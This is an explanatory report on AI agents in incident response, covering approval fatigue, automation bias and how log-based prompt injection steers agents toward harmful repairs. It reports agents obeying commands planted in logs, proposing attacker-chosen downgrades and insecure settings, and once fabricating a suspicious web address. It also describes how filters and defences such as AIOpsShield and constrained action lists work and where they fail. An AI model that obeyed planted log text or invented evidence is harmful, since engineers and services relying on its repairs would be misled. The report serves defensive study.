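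DynamoDB recovered in just under three hours, but other services took longer. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had such a large backlog that tasks expired before it could finish them. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines.

Another automatic safeguard then took working equipment out of service because health checks on AWS's network load balancers were alternately failing and passing. The checks were testing new servers before the servers' network settings had arrived. Engineers stopped the resulting connection errors by turning off automatic failover, the feature that moves traffic away from equipment that seems unhealthy. The whole disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours.

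AWS's account does not mention AI, but an AI agent can make the same mistake as the delayed Enactor. If it investigates for 15 minutes and then waits for approval, the system may have changed by the time it acts. In the payment case, another engineer might have released a corrected version 43 in the meantime, and a late rollback would remove it.

A rare outage of this size can outweigh many small savings. A tool that shortened every incident by five minutes would need about 175 incidents to save as much time as this outage lasted. An average over ordinary incidents gives little indication of how often such an outage will occur.

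After the outage, AWS turned off DynamoDB's address automation worldwide until it could fix the defect and add protection against wrong plans. It also decided to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

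## Do operators trust the suggestions too much?

Nobody seems to have measured how often on-call engineers approve a wrong repair. In the nearest experiment, people approving a coding agent's commands rejected a planted dangerous command only 14% of the time. Records and interviews from real operations are more reassuring, showing that engineers and security analysts often reject a tool's recommended action even when they accept the evidence behind it.

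### Errors of trust and distrust

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that look for security flaws in code, summarises the research on automation bias in people and distinguishes two kinds of error.

An error of commission means following wrong advice, as when an engineer approves more servers for the payment service even though the extra calls are only retries.

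An error of omission means missing a problem that the tool did not flag. If the tool reports that the rollback worked but doesn't flag the queued payments, the engineer may close the incident too early. These errors are probably harder to notice, because the engineer has no proposal to disagree with.

Diligent operators can make either error. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found automation bias in experts as well as beginners. According to *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), they concluded that this bias arises from how attention works and not from mere carelessness.

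The opposite fault is disuse, which means ignoring a tool when it is right. False alarms often cause it. An engineer woken by several false alarms may dismiss the next warning, even if it is real.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that over-reliance is a behavior rather than a feeling. An engineer who distrusts a tool but approves its repair at 3 a.m. to get back to bed is still relying on it too much. The repairs engineers approve are therefore better evidence of over-reliance than what they say about their trust.

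### Evidence from real operations

The most direct evidence from on-call engineers is a small interview study. In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) tested a read-only agent that posts a diagnosis and suggested fixes in the chat channel where a company's engineers handle incidents. They planted ten faults in a test system, and the agent named the right cause each time. They then showed some of its reports to six of the company's engineers. All six used the diagnosis to form a first hypothesis but questioned the recommended fixes. One said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it."

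Two raters scored the agent's ten reports, and a practising on-call engineer then lowered four ratings where both had given full marks. In one of these cases, the agent correctly found that a program would not start because its image, the packaged copy of the program, did not exist. It then advised searching Amazon's image registry, although the image came from a different registry, Docker Hub. Both raters had accepted this advice.

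ARGUS also gives each report a confidence label. A fixed rule calculates it from the share of the agent's data queries that succeeded and the kinds of background material the agent found. The three reports with the worst scores all get the top label, "Very High", because every query had worked. Two of the engineers found the label useful, while three ignored it or thought it harmful. One warned that showing high confidence too early could send a team in the wrong direction.

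The engineers also described a real incident in which ARGUS correctly reported that a job had failed because its image could not be downloaded. The report left out the underlying cause, which was that an automatic AWS clean-up policy had deleted the image. ARGUS had no access to AWS, and nothing in the report showed that it was incomplete.

The study covers six people at one company, who mostly judged reports in a calm interview. They might be less sceptical during a real outage at night.

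In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an agent that investigates security alerts and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. They compared 108 of its drafts, written for real alerts at a university's security operations centre, with the reports that six analysts eventually filed. The analysts kept at least some of the text in 91% of cases, but they agreed with the verdict in only 67% and kept the recommendation in 69%. When they deleted a recommended action, they usually left the rest of the draft almost unchanged.

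These analysts changed 36 of the agent's verdicts, but they made 34 of those less serious, and they agreed with all 38 of its "benign" verdicts. If the agent missed a real intrusion among those 38, the analysts missed it too. No one independently checked the verdicts, so the study can't show whether this happened.

The results also suggest how disuse could develop. The agent marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 had the same trigger, a connection to a tunnelling service that students commonly use. The analysts were probably right, but an intruder who used that service would trigger the same alert.

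In one draft, the agent listed a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any data it had retrieved. The analyst asked where the address had come from and discovered that the agent had made it up. Banstola and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign of vigilance, but the analysts sent a follow-up message of any kind on only 17 of the 108 tickets.

Surveys suggest that software developers review AI agents' work less thoroughly under pressure. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes reduce or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions. The rest would struggle to find out how many wrong actions they had approved.

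### What a high approval rate shows

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, where people stop reading requests closely because they receive so many.

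A high approval rate alone does not prove that operators trust the suggestions too much. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, three of them dangerous. An operator who rejects only those three has a 97% approval rate, and so does one who approves them and rejects three harmless requests. To tell these operators apart, someone has to know which requests were dangerous.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. During each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

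The decline fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who click quickly may get through more requests, which could also explain the decline. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was using the result to promote a feature that approves commands automatically. An engineer changing a live payment service has more to lose and would presumably read more carefully. An engineer who caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did would still miss about 59% of them.

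### Experiments in other fields

The largest of the experiments used a task unrelated to software. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check ten greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and knew which were wrong. Each participant could see the original table and the rules for reading it.

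How many errors people caught depended heavily on the kind of error:

| Error in the AI's figure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A spelling error, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules for counting emissions | 31% |

People also rejected good advice. One figure was correct, but recognizing this required knowing the technical difference between two ways of counting emissions. Only 21% of participants handled it correctly.

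In one study, half the participants had to supply the right value whenever they rejected a figure, which led them to reject fewer figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this effect as evidence of automation bias, but the participants' overall accuracy barely changed because they also rejected fewer correct figures. Incident tools often create a similar imbalance, since approving a repair takes one click and rejecting it means investigating the fault by hand.

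People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, which suggests that a few good or bad experiences don't quickly change how closely people check.

Google asks its engineers to do a similar task. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, when an engineer declares an incident mitigated, software suggests which repair the engineer applied. The engineer accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion, and Google adds the answer to the reference data it uses to score its agents. The engineer should know the right answer, but if tired engineers accept slightly wrong suggestions, the errors enter the data that help Google decide when to give an agent more authority.

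Experts seem less likely than paid online participants to trust suggestions too much. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that suited their work. Three of the nine also did this, and those three had much weaker evidence of bias.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the sample was above a 25% threshold. Those 560 include cases where the AI was right, so the experts followed more than 7% of the wrong advice. Time pressure did not make these errors more common, but it seemed to make them larger.

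Too little trust can be a more common problem than too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The cadets' training does not seem to have made them more willing to accept good advice.

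An on-call engineer is an expert with a stake in the result, which suggests less automation bias than among paid study participants. But the engineer may also be tired and hurried, and the errors that matter are usually conceptual. For example, if the system suggests restarting the payment service when it needs a rollback, there is no typo to alert the engineer to the mistake.

An engineer's expertise also varies from one incident to the next. The engineers in Senja and colleagues' study estimated that ARGUS could save 20 to 30 minutes on an unfamiliar messaging system, but only two to five minutes on routine faults. The advice is therefore most useful on unfamiliar systems, where engineers are least able to check it.

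### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose a tool's advice is right with probability *a*, and a reviewer catches wrong advice with probability *d*. A wrong action goes through when the advice is wrong and the reviewer misses it:

P(wrong action goes through) = (1 − *a*) × (1 − *d*)

Let *a* = 0.6, close to the best model's average pass rate on Fu and colleagues' strict repair test. Let *d* = 0.3, close to the rate at which Beck and colleagues' participants caught conceptual errors. A wrong action then goes through in 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of cases. With a much better tool (*a* = 0.95) and a less watchful reviewer (*d* = 0.1), a wrong action goes through in 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% of cases.

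| Per 100 proposals | Wrong | Caught | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.6, *d* = 0.3 | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| *a* = 0.95, *d* = 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The second team is much safer, almost entirely because of its tool. Its reviewer stops one wrong action in every 200 proposals. A wrong proposal has a 90% chance of going through, compared with 70% for the first team.

There are two reasons to expect *d* to fall as *a* rises. One is that engineers get less practice with wrong proposals. An engineer who handles five incidents a month would see two wrong proposals a month from the first tool, but only one every four months from the second.

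As a tool improves, its obvious mistakes may disappear first, so reviewers could catch a smaller share of its errors even if they are just as careful. Suppose an early tool makes 20 obvious errors and 20 conceptual ones per 100 proposals, and reviewers catch 82% of the obvious errors and 31% of the conceptual ones, as in the emissions experiment. They catch about 23 of the 40, or 57%. If a later version makes only five errors, all conceptual, the same reviewers catch 31% of them.

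A fall in *d* could even cancel out a modest improvement in the tool. If *a* rose from 0.6 to 0.7 and *d* fell from 0.3 to below about 0.07, more wrong actions would go through, though a fall that steep seems unlikely. A company is more likely to lose the benefit by using the better tool more often. If 28% of proposals lead to wrong actions, 100 proposals a month produce 28 of them. At 4.5%, 1,000 proposals a month produce 45.

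The formula leaves out the good repairs that a reviewer rejects. If the second team's reviewer also rejects 3% of correct proposals, the review delays almost six good repairs for every wrong one it stops, out of 200 proposals. The review may still be worth it, because one wrong repair can do far more damage than several delays. The formula also leaves out errors of omission, which a reviewer can't prevent by rejecting a proposal.

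### Testing the remedies

#### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to make their own decision first. A possible explanation, which Siddique draws from safety engineering, is that someone who starts from an AI's analysis tends to check what is in it instead of looking for what it missed. Siddique's theoretical model assumes, without measurements, that such reviewers spend 60% to 70% of their effort on this checking.

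During an outage, an engineer who has to wait several minutes for a tool such as Meta's Diviner could write down a suspected cause before seeing the tool's findings, without delaying the response. Google's AI Alert delivers its findings with the alert, so writing down a cause first would add a delay. Nobody appears to have tested this method on live incidents.

#### Links to evidence

The security centre's experience suggests that people value evidence they can check for themselves, such as the source links in Google's AI Alert. In the first four weeks of the study, the analysts used the agent on only three tickets. Banstola and colleagues then added automatic screenshots of the pages the agent had consulted, which the model could not invent. In the last four weeks, the analysts used the agent on 48% of the centre's tickets, although other changes to the agent probably contributed.

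This shows that evidence makes people more willing to use a tool, but not that it helps them catch mistakes. Genuine evidence can also support a wrong conclusion. One alert included a link to a known piece of malware as background. The agent looked the malware up and reported it as if someone had found it on the computer in question. A screenshot of that lookup would have been genuine. The analyst overruled the agent.

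#### Explanations

Explanations can increase over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. They reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested four styles of explanation on 12 security analysts and 12 students, who classified simulated alerts. They were right 65% of the time when they saw only a confidence display and 71% with a short written reason. Accuracy rose to 78% when they saw what would have changed the tool's recommendation, and to 82% with a confidence display and an optional written reason. Some novices accepted the fluent written reasons uncritically.

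The test was small, and Rajhans works for a company that sells security software. The test had no group without explanations, and its results don't separate out how people handled wrong advice, so it can't show which style best prevents automation bias. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) says that few studies have examined how such displays affect security analysts' decisions.

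Saying what would change the recommendation still looks promising for incidents, because it can give the engineer a quick check. In the payment case, the tool could report that it would not have identified version 42 as the cause if memory were also rising in the data centre that still runs version 41. The engineer could then test the main argument for the rollback by looking at one graph.

#### Planted errors

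*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewers catch. This measures *d* directly, as Anthropic did with its testers. The paper also suggests tracking whether people spend less time on each review while their approval rate stays the same.

A company that plants errors on a live service has to make sure that approving one has no effect, and it should not delay a real repair to test an engineer. Drills are safer, though people may be more alert when they know they are in one. Small teams will also get imprecise estimates. If engineers catch six of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%.

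#### Fewer and larger decisions

Asking for approval more often can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. The second uses up the reviewer's attention on routine actions, so a dangerous action is more likely to get through. This result comes from a mathematical model, not from observing people, but it is consistent with the decline Anthropic measured over long sessions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity treat approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

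People seem to engage more with a plan than with a stream of commands. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some users will reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because the plan is wrong. Still, an engineer may well review one complete repair plan more carefully than ten separate commands. Which actions should need approval depends partly on the technical limits around the tool, which a later section covers.

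### Loss of skill

Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about automated industrial processes. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest, often the hardest, to people. People are also expected to take over when the automation fails, but they lose the skills to do so if they rarely use them.

As agents such as Google's AI Operator take over minor incidents, engineers will get less practice on ordinary faults but will still have to handle the strangest ones.

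Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google nevertheless call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual intervention skills artificially when they can't keep up with the growth of the work. They expect AI to help developers produce up to four times as much code. They think engineers should move from repairing services to setting limits for AI agents, checking the reference data and supervising the agents' behaviour.

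Google's advice seems premature for most companies, though it may make sense once agents can handle the cases where automation now fails. People still have to step in when that happens, as they did in most of the incidents Nash studied and in the AWS outage of October 2025. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people can safely lose speed at mental arithmetic, because calculators are highly reliable and the skill is narrow. Diagnosing an outage is a much broader skill, and the tools for it are far less reliable than calculators.

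Neither side has good measurements from incident response. Near the end of the four-month trial in the security centre, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion" (the agent's name). That shows dependence but not necessarily a loss of skill, and the same analyst said the agent left more time to examine each ticket in depth.

Beginners may be affected differently, because they have not yet learned the skills that experts might lose. An engineer with three months at the company told Senja and colleagues that an ARGUS report gave enough background to find the next step in an unfamiliar system. But *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people given fluent AI help felt strongly that they understood, yet learned the least. A company could check whether its engineers are learning by having them diagnose a few staged faults without the tool each quarter and comparing their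 results over time.

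## Can an attacker steer the recommendation?

An attacker can steer the recommendation, often without breaking into anything. Programs record what outsiders send them, and a monitoring tool reads those records as evidence. An outsider can therefore plant a false explanation of a fault, along with a harmful repair. In the main study of such attacks, AI agents proposed the attacker's repair in about 90% of trials. Several defences stopped most or all of the attacks their designers tried, but few researchers have tested them against an attacker who adapts.

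### How outsiders' text becomes evidence

Suppose a customer of the shop in the payment example enters a discount code that doesn't exist. The payment service rejects the order and logs the code, because an engineer may need it to find out what went wrong. The customer has now chosen part of the text in the log. It is probably a typing error, but it could also be a sentence that looks like advice from the payment team.

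*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a paper on investigating cloud intrusions, points out that when a cloud provider records requests faithfully, as it should, it passes any text written by an outsider to every program that reads the log. This has little effect on software that only counts errors, but a language model reads that text along with everything else and may not distinguish an engineer's note from an outsider's.

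Indirect prompt injection means planting text in material that a model will read. It requires no special access in this setting. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) notes that any user who can cause an error can get text into a log if the error message repeats what the user typed.

Commercial tools are exposed too. According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, the security firm Tenet sent fake error reports to companies through Sentry, a service that collects software errors. By Tenet's own count, AI coding assistants at more than 100 companies then ran its test code. Sentry added a filter, but SC Media's *'GhostJacking' attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that in August 2026 Tenet demonstrated a similar technique on agents connected to Sentry, Cloudflare and Datadog.

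### Steering an agent towards a harmful repair

The most detailed study is *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026). They used three demonstration applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking site. An AI agent could read each application's telemetry, run commands and submit a repair. The attacker knew nothing about the agent and could use only the application's public interface.

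The applications had no fault at all. The attacker caused the errors that set off the alert, and the resulting records contained the attacker's explanation and suggested fix. The researchers tried to induce three kinds of harmful repair:

- installing software from a source the attacker controls
- replacing a program with an older version that has known security holes
- weakening a security setting, for example by removing encryption from health checks

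The agents proposed the attacker's repair in about 90% of 180 trials. The rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with the newer GPT-4.1. Downgrades succeeded most often, at 93%, probably because returning to an earlier version is a normal response to an incident. A trial counted as a success once the agent proposed the repair, so the study doesn't show how many of these proposals an engineer would have approved.

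Some agents made the false advice more convincing by looking up real details, such as the exact version of the server software, and adding them to the attacker's explanation. An engineer reviewing the proposal might reasonably take these accurate details as a sign of a careful investigation.

Crude attacks failed. When the researchers planted standard phrases telling the agent to ignore its instructions, it never proposed the attacker's repair, and in just over half of the runs it recognised the attack. The text that worked instead offered an answer to the question the agent was already investigating.

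Both models are old, but newer ones may have the same weakness. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on simulated tasks such as email and banking. Planted instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time, while planted false data succeeded 49%.

#### When agents obey what they read in a log

Shah gave eight models tools for running commands and cloud logs that contained a planted command. Shah intercepted every command the models tried to run before it could do harm. Llama 3.3 70B tried to run the planted command exactly as written in 86% of trials, GPT-4o in 53% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

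Models sometimes did something risky even after recognising an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the planted text in 72% of trials, but in 19% of trials it tried to run some other command that Shah's software classed as dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and tried to run the rest.

Llama also tried to run dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs. Some of those logs described repairs that engineers had already finished. An agent that treats such a record as an instruction could cause an outage even without an attacker.

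When Shah told the models to report their findings and not carry out fixes, Llama still tried to run the planted command in 30% of trials, while every other model did so in fewer than 2%. This instruction helps, but it is a weaker safeguard than giving the agent only read-only tools.

### Misleading the person who reads the advice

An agent that can't make changes itself can still mislead an engineer who acts on its advice. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) studied this risk in security monitoring. They had GPT-4o mini, which had no power to act, read artificial logs of attacks and label each one, summarise it or recommend a response. Text planted in the logs was meant to make the attack look harmless.

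These are the success rates without any defence, with 120 attack logs for each figure:

| Planted text | Attack labelled harmless | Misleading summary | Advice not to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direct order to the model | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| A false claim of authority | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| An imitation of the log's own structure | 17% | 96% | 39% |

The misleading summaries rarely called the attack harmless outright. Most left it out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to do anything. Software that searched for the word "benign" would miss nearly all of them, and a busy analyst might too.

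Pandey and Bhujang did not test human analysts, and they used one small, older model, so their percentages may not apply to current tools. But a similar weakness appeared in a real product, Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, which can analyse a customer's logs. According to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), an attacker could plant text in the logs that might trick the user into opening a phishing link. Tenable's *The Trifecta* lists the flaw as fixed.

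### Defences and their limits

#### Filtering out planted instructions

A filter checks text for signs of an attack before the model reads it. Ordinary filters do badly on logs. In Shah's test, Microsoft's filter caught one of 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both flagged the same text outside a log. The surrounding timestamps and service names seem to make an attack look routine. In tests by Pasquini and colleagues, filters from Microsoft and Meta missed every attack, and a third filter, DataSentinel, missed 85%.

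*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result for tools that collect security alerts and respond to them. The paper's filter uses a language model to check whether a log entry merely describes an attack or contains instructions to the reader. The filter raised detection from 25% to 94.5% of 200 attacks and mistakenly blocked only one of 1,000 harmless log lines. It also raised the median time per request from 0.3 to 14 seconds, which is acceptable when a person will review the repair anyway.

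However, the researchers built these attacks from public collections of harmful requests, disguising some of them with encoded text or lookalike letters. A log entry that recommends a downgrade in calm language looks very different, so the 94.5% is a poor guide to whether the filter would stop the attacks in the study by Pasquini and colleagues.

#### Separating data from instructions

Designers can also mark outsiders' text as data and tell the model not to follow instructions in it. In Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, this lowered the attacks' average success rate from 26.6% to 17.3%. Adding a keyword filter lowered it to 13.2%. Marking the text and limiting the model to a few fixed answers lowered it to 11.8%.

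Those averages include attacks that never worked, so they understate the remaining danger. Even with fixed answers, text that imitated the log's structure distorted 38% of summaries. With fixed answers, false claims of authority caused 33% of attacks to be labelled harmless, compared with 15% when the researchers only marked the text as data.

A stricter design called CaMeL stores outsiders' text separately and has a second, isolated model extract the values a task needs. In the tests with GPT-5.2, this cut the success rate of attacks using false data from 49% to 25%. The isolated model could still extract the wrong values.

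Separating instructions from data can't solve the whole problem, because a diagnosis has to depend on data. If an attacker plants a false log entry showing that the payment database is refusing connections, a tool can treat the entry strictly as data and still base its diagnosis on it.

#### Cleaning the telemetry

Pasquini and colleagues' own defence, AIOpsShield, removes outsiders' text from telemetry before the agent sees it. The defenders first send a harmless marker through every public entry point of their application, then search the telemetry for it to find which parts of each record an outsider can write. The software then builds a template for each kind of record.

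When the agent later requests a log, AIOpsShield replaces the outsider's text with a neutral label such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell when one user caused many errors. Engineers can read the original records.

When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. The cleaning also seemed to have little effect on the agent's performance when there was no attacker. On 12 ordinary tasks, each run three times, the agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without cleaning and 17 of 36 with it.

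But those 12 tasks involved only two kinds of fault, a wrong port number and a missing database user, and neither required the agent to read what customers had typed. Some faults do require it. For example, if an unusual character in a customer's name crashes the payment service, the cleaning would remove the best clue, and an engineer would have to look at the original log.

Cleaning also fails if the defenders overlook an entry point or if a record has no regular structure. In the payment example, version 42 might add an error message that includes customers' text, so the shop would need to search for entry points again after each release. An attacker who can tamper with the agent's tools or other sources of information can bypass the cleaning.

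#### Limiting advice to a short list of commands

Koutidis and colleagues also limit what a successful attack can achieve. Their model chooses from a short list of actions, such as blocking a network address, stopping a program or disabling a user account, and supplies the target, but it can't write commands. Separate software checks that the target has the right format, builds the command from a template and scans it for dangerous content.

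In a trial with 54 staged alerts, the model proposed 41 actions. Thirty-six were correct proposals to block the attacker's address. One was meant to stop a program but gave the target in the wrong format, so the check would have rejected it. The other four would have blocked an address when the right response was to disable a user account. All 41 waited for a person's approval and nobody ran them, so the trial did not test the commands' effects.

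The list prevents an attacker from inventing a command, but the attacker can still influence which permitted command is chosen. A correctly formatted network address can still belong to the payment database. The list is better suited to containing an intruder than to repairing a service. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that patches and rollbacks would require a longer list or human approval.

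Allowing rollbacks would give an attacker a useful option, since downgrades were the most successful attack in the study by Pasquini and colleagues. A company could reduce this risk by limiting them to versions without known security holes.

### Known attacks and new ones

A defence that stops every attack in a test may have learned to recognise only those attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) shows how much this can matter, using a simulation of a very large company's systems in which language models decided which security alerts to close. Gemini 4 never closed an alert because of fixed instructions to the model in the attacker's text, so it would have got a perfect score on a test that used only such instructions.

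Canale then had another model write cover stories for the attacker, such as a claim that a suspicious program was part of authorised maintenance. This model saw only whether the alert had been closed and could then try a different story. Of the attacks it had not already closed by mistake, Gemini 4 closed 17% after the first story and no more after three further attempts. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, closed 22% after one attempt and 56% within eight. Extra rules that let the models close only lower-risk alerts, and only with high confidence, cut the final figures to 8% and 30%.

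Real attackers usually can't see whether an alert has been closed, so they would find it harder to adapt. But they can try many times and need to succeed only once. If each attempt had an independent 11.8% chance, the average under Pandey and Bhujang's best defence, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 72% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.118)¹⁰ ≈ 0.72

The results for Gemini 4 suggest that attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower. The average success rate for single attempts therefore can't show how well a defence would hold up against a persistent attacker.

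Cleaning depends less on recognising an attack, because it removes outsiders' text whatever the text says. But an attacker may be able to steer the recommendation without using text. A flood of fake orders would increase traffic, and a tool that misclassified the increase as customer demand might recommend more servers. Cleaning wouldn't prevent this, because the traffic measurements would be accurate and contain no text to remove.

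A tool is harder to fool when its conclusion rests on several kinds of evidence. In Canale's complete system, the adaptive attacker tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time, because each attack had also raised an alert that the attacker's text could not reach. This result did not fully carry over to three new simulations, where the model hid four attacks by closing all their alerts, even without an adaptive attacker.

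A company could require repairs to have support from at least one source that outsiders can't write to. In the payment incident, the release history and the comparison of memory use between the two data centres would both qualify, but a log entry that recommends a rollback would not.

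## Which safeguards contain a wrong fix, and when should a tool act alone?

A company can limit the harm from a wrong repair by restricting what the tool can do, checking each action before it runs and reversing it if the service gets worse. These safeguards suit narrow, reversible repairs but help much less with repairs that delete data, charge customers or cause trouble hours later. A tool should act alone only when waiting for a reviewer would do more harm than the mistakes the reviewer would catch.

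### From request to emergency stop

At Google, AI Operator can choose a repair but can't run it. It sends a request to Actus, a control layer that Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe as a safety gateway for all autonomous changes to live systems. Actus enforces fixed limits, which stay the same when Google replaces the model behind AI Operator.

#### Limits set in advance

Least privilege means giving a tool only the access its task requires. Google's agents have their own identities and receive access on demand. If an agent used an engineer's standing credentials, one bad prompt could bring down services worldwide. In the payment incident, the agent would need permission to change the payment service's version, but not to access its database. Google also sets rate limits and automatic cut-offs for agents that get stuck in a loop.

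The next limit is a list of permitted operations. Actus offers each agent a filtered catalogue of repairs, such as moving traffic or adding capacity. The agent in *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) can propose only seven kinds of action. Separate software checks each proposal and, if it rejects one, returns the rule that the proposal broke. The agent gets up to three attempts.

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a list of permitted operations helps in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* They planted five kinds of fault in a demonstration social network. When a language model could run any repair it wrote, 25.6% of the previously healthy services got worse. Restricting the model to five types of operation cut this to 14.2% and raised the recovery rate from 64% to 78%. However, a list can't prevent a permitted operation on the wrong target, such as restarting a healthy database.

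Google therefore also builds limits into the tools. Before a tool takes a cluster of machines out of service, it checks that enough capacity remains, whether an agent or an engineer made the request.

#### Checks before the action runs

A dry run shows what an action would change without making the change. Google requires one from every system its agents use. For the payment rollback, a dry run might list the ten copies and the version each would receive. The list would expose a wrong target but could not show whether payments would speed up.

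A tool can go further by simulating a fix before applying it. GuardedAct, Cai and colleagues' system, replays the last five minutes of telemetry through simple stand-ins for the real services, applies the proposed action to them, and follows the effects for 60 simulated seconds. The check adds about eight seconds to the repair. With this check and a rule for sending risky actions to a person, only 5.2% of healthy services got worse and 87.4% of incidents recovered, though people had to review 35% of the actions. Sixty simulated seconds is too short to reveal some faults, such as the payment leak, which returns an hour after a restart.

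Actus also checks the request against the current state of the system, confirming that the action relates to an open incident and checking for other changes in progress. If an engineer had just released a corrected version 43 of the payment service, this check could stop a late rollback from removing it. Google's risk assessment also takes into account the time of day, other incidents and how much more failure the service's standard allows.

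If AI Operator asks to act alone and Actus finds a high risk or an unusual state, Actus automatically changes the request to approve-then-act and sends it to an engineer. This can happen even for a repair AI Operator has made many times. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how often Actus makes this change or how many wrong repairs it has prevented.

Such a check depends on a good measure of risk, and a single score can hide a serious danger. GuardedAct calculates:

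rollback confidence = 1 − (*B* ÷ *B*max) × (1 − *r*)

Here *B* is the action's estimated blast radius, *B*max is the largest blast radius among the candidate repairs, and *r* rates from 0 to 1 how easily operators can reverse that type of action. The default threshold for acting alone is 0.6. GuardedAct sets *r* at 0.9 for undoing a configuration change, so that action always scores at least 0.9 and passes the threshold, no matter how many services it might harm.

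*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sets separate limits for blast radius, reversibility and uncertainty. An action that exceeds any one of them can't run automatically. In its example, restarting a database and clearing a cache each have a 70% chance of success, but the restart affects far more of the system and is much harder to reverse.

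On a demonstration train-booking system, the method's rate of false repairs, meaning those that failed or made things worse, was 11.2%, compared with 18.3% for a fixed runbook and 21.4% for a language model without a risk check. But the method also sent 36.5% of decisions to a person. If the 11.2% is a share of all decisions, at least 17.6% of the repairs it ran itself were false, which is hardly better than the runbook. The method also missed its own target of at most 10%.

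The engineer decides whether to approve the action after these checks, so they can use the results. As an earlier section showed, reviewers miss many wrong actions, so the remaining safeguards are designed for cases where a wrong action is approved.

#### Limits while the repair takes effect

A limited first rollout applies the repair to a small part of the system. Zhao and colleagues recommend this for operational changes in general. The payment tool could roll back one of the service's ten copies, monitor it for two minutes and then roll back the other nine. A wrong rollback would then directly affect only a tenth of the service. However, the pause would add about 3,000 orders to the queue, and some repairs can't be divided this way, such as a change to a shared traffic rule, which affects everyone at once.

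The tool then has to check whether the system has recovered. Actus keeps querying the infrastructure to find out whether the action succeeded. Zhao and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand which measurements must return to normal, and reversing the change if they don't.

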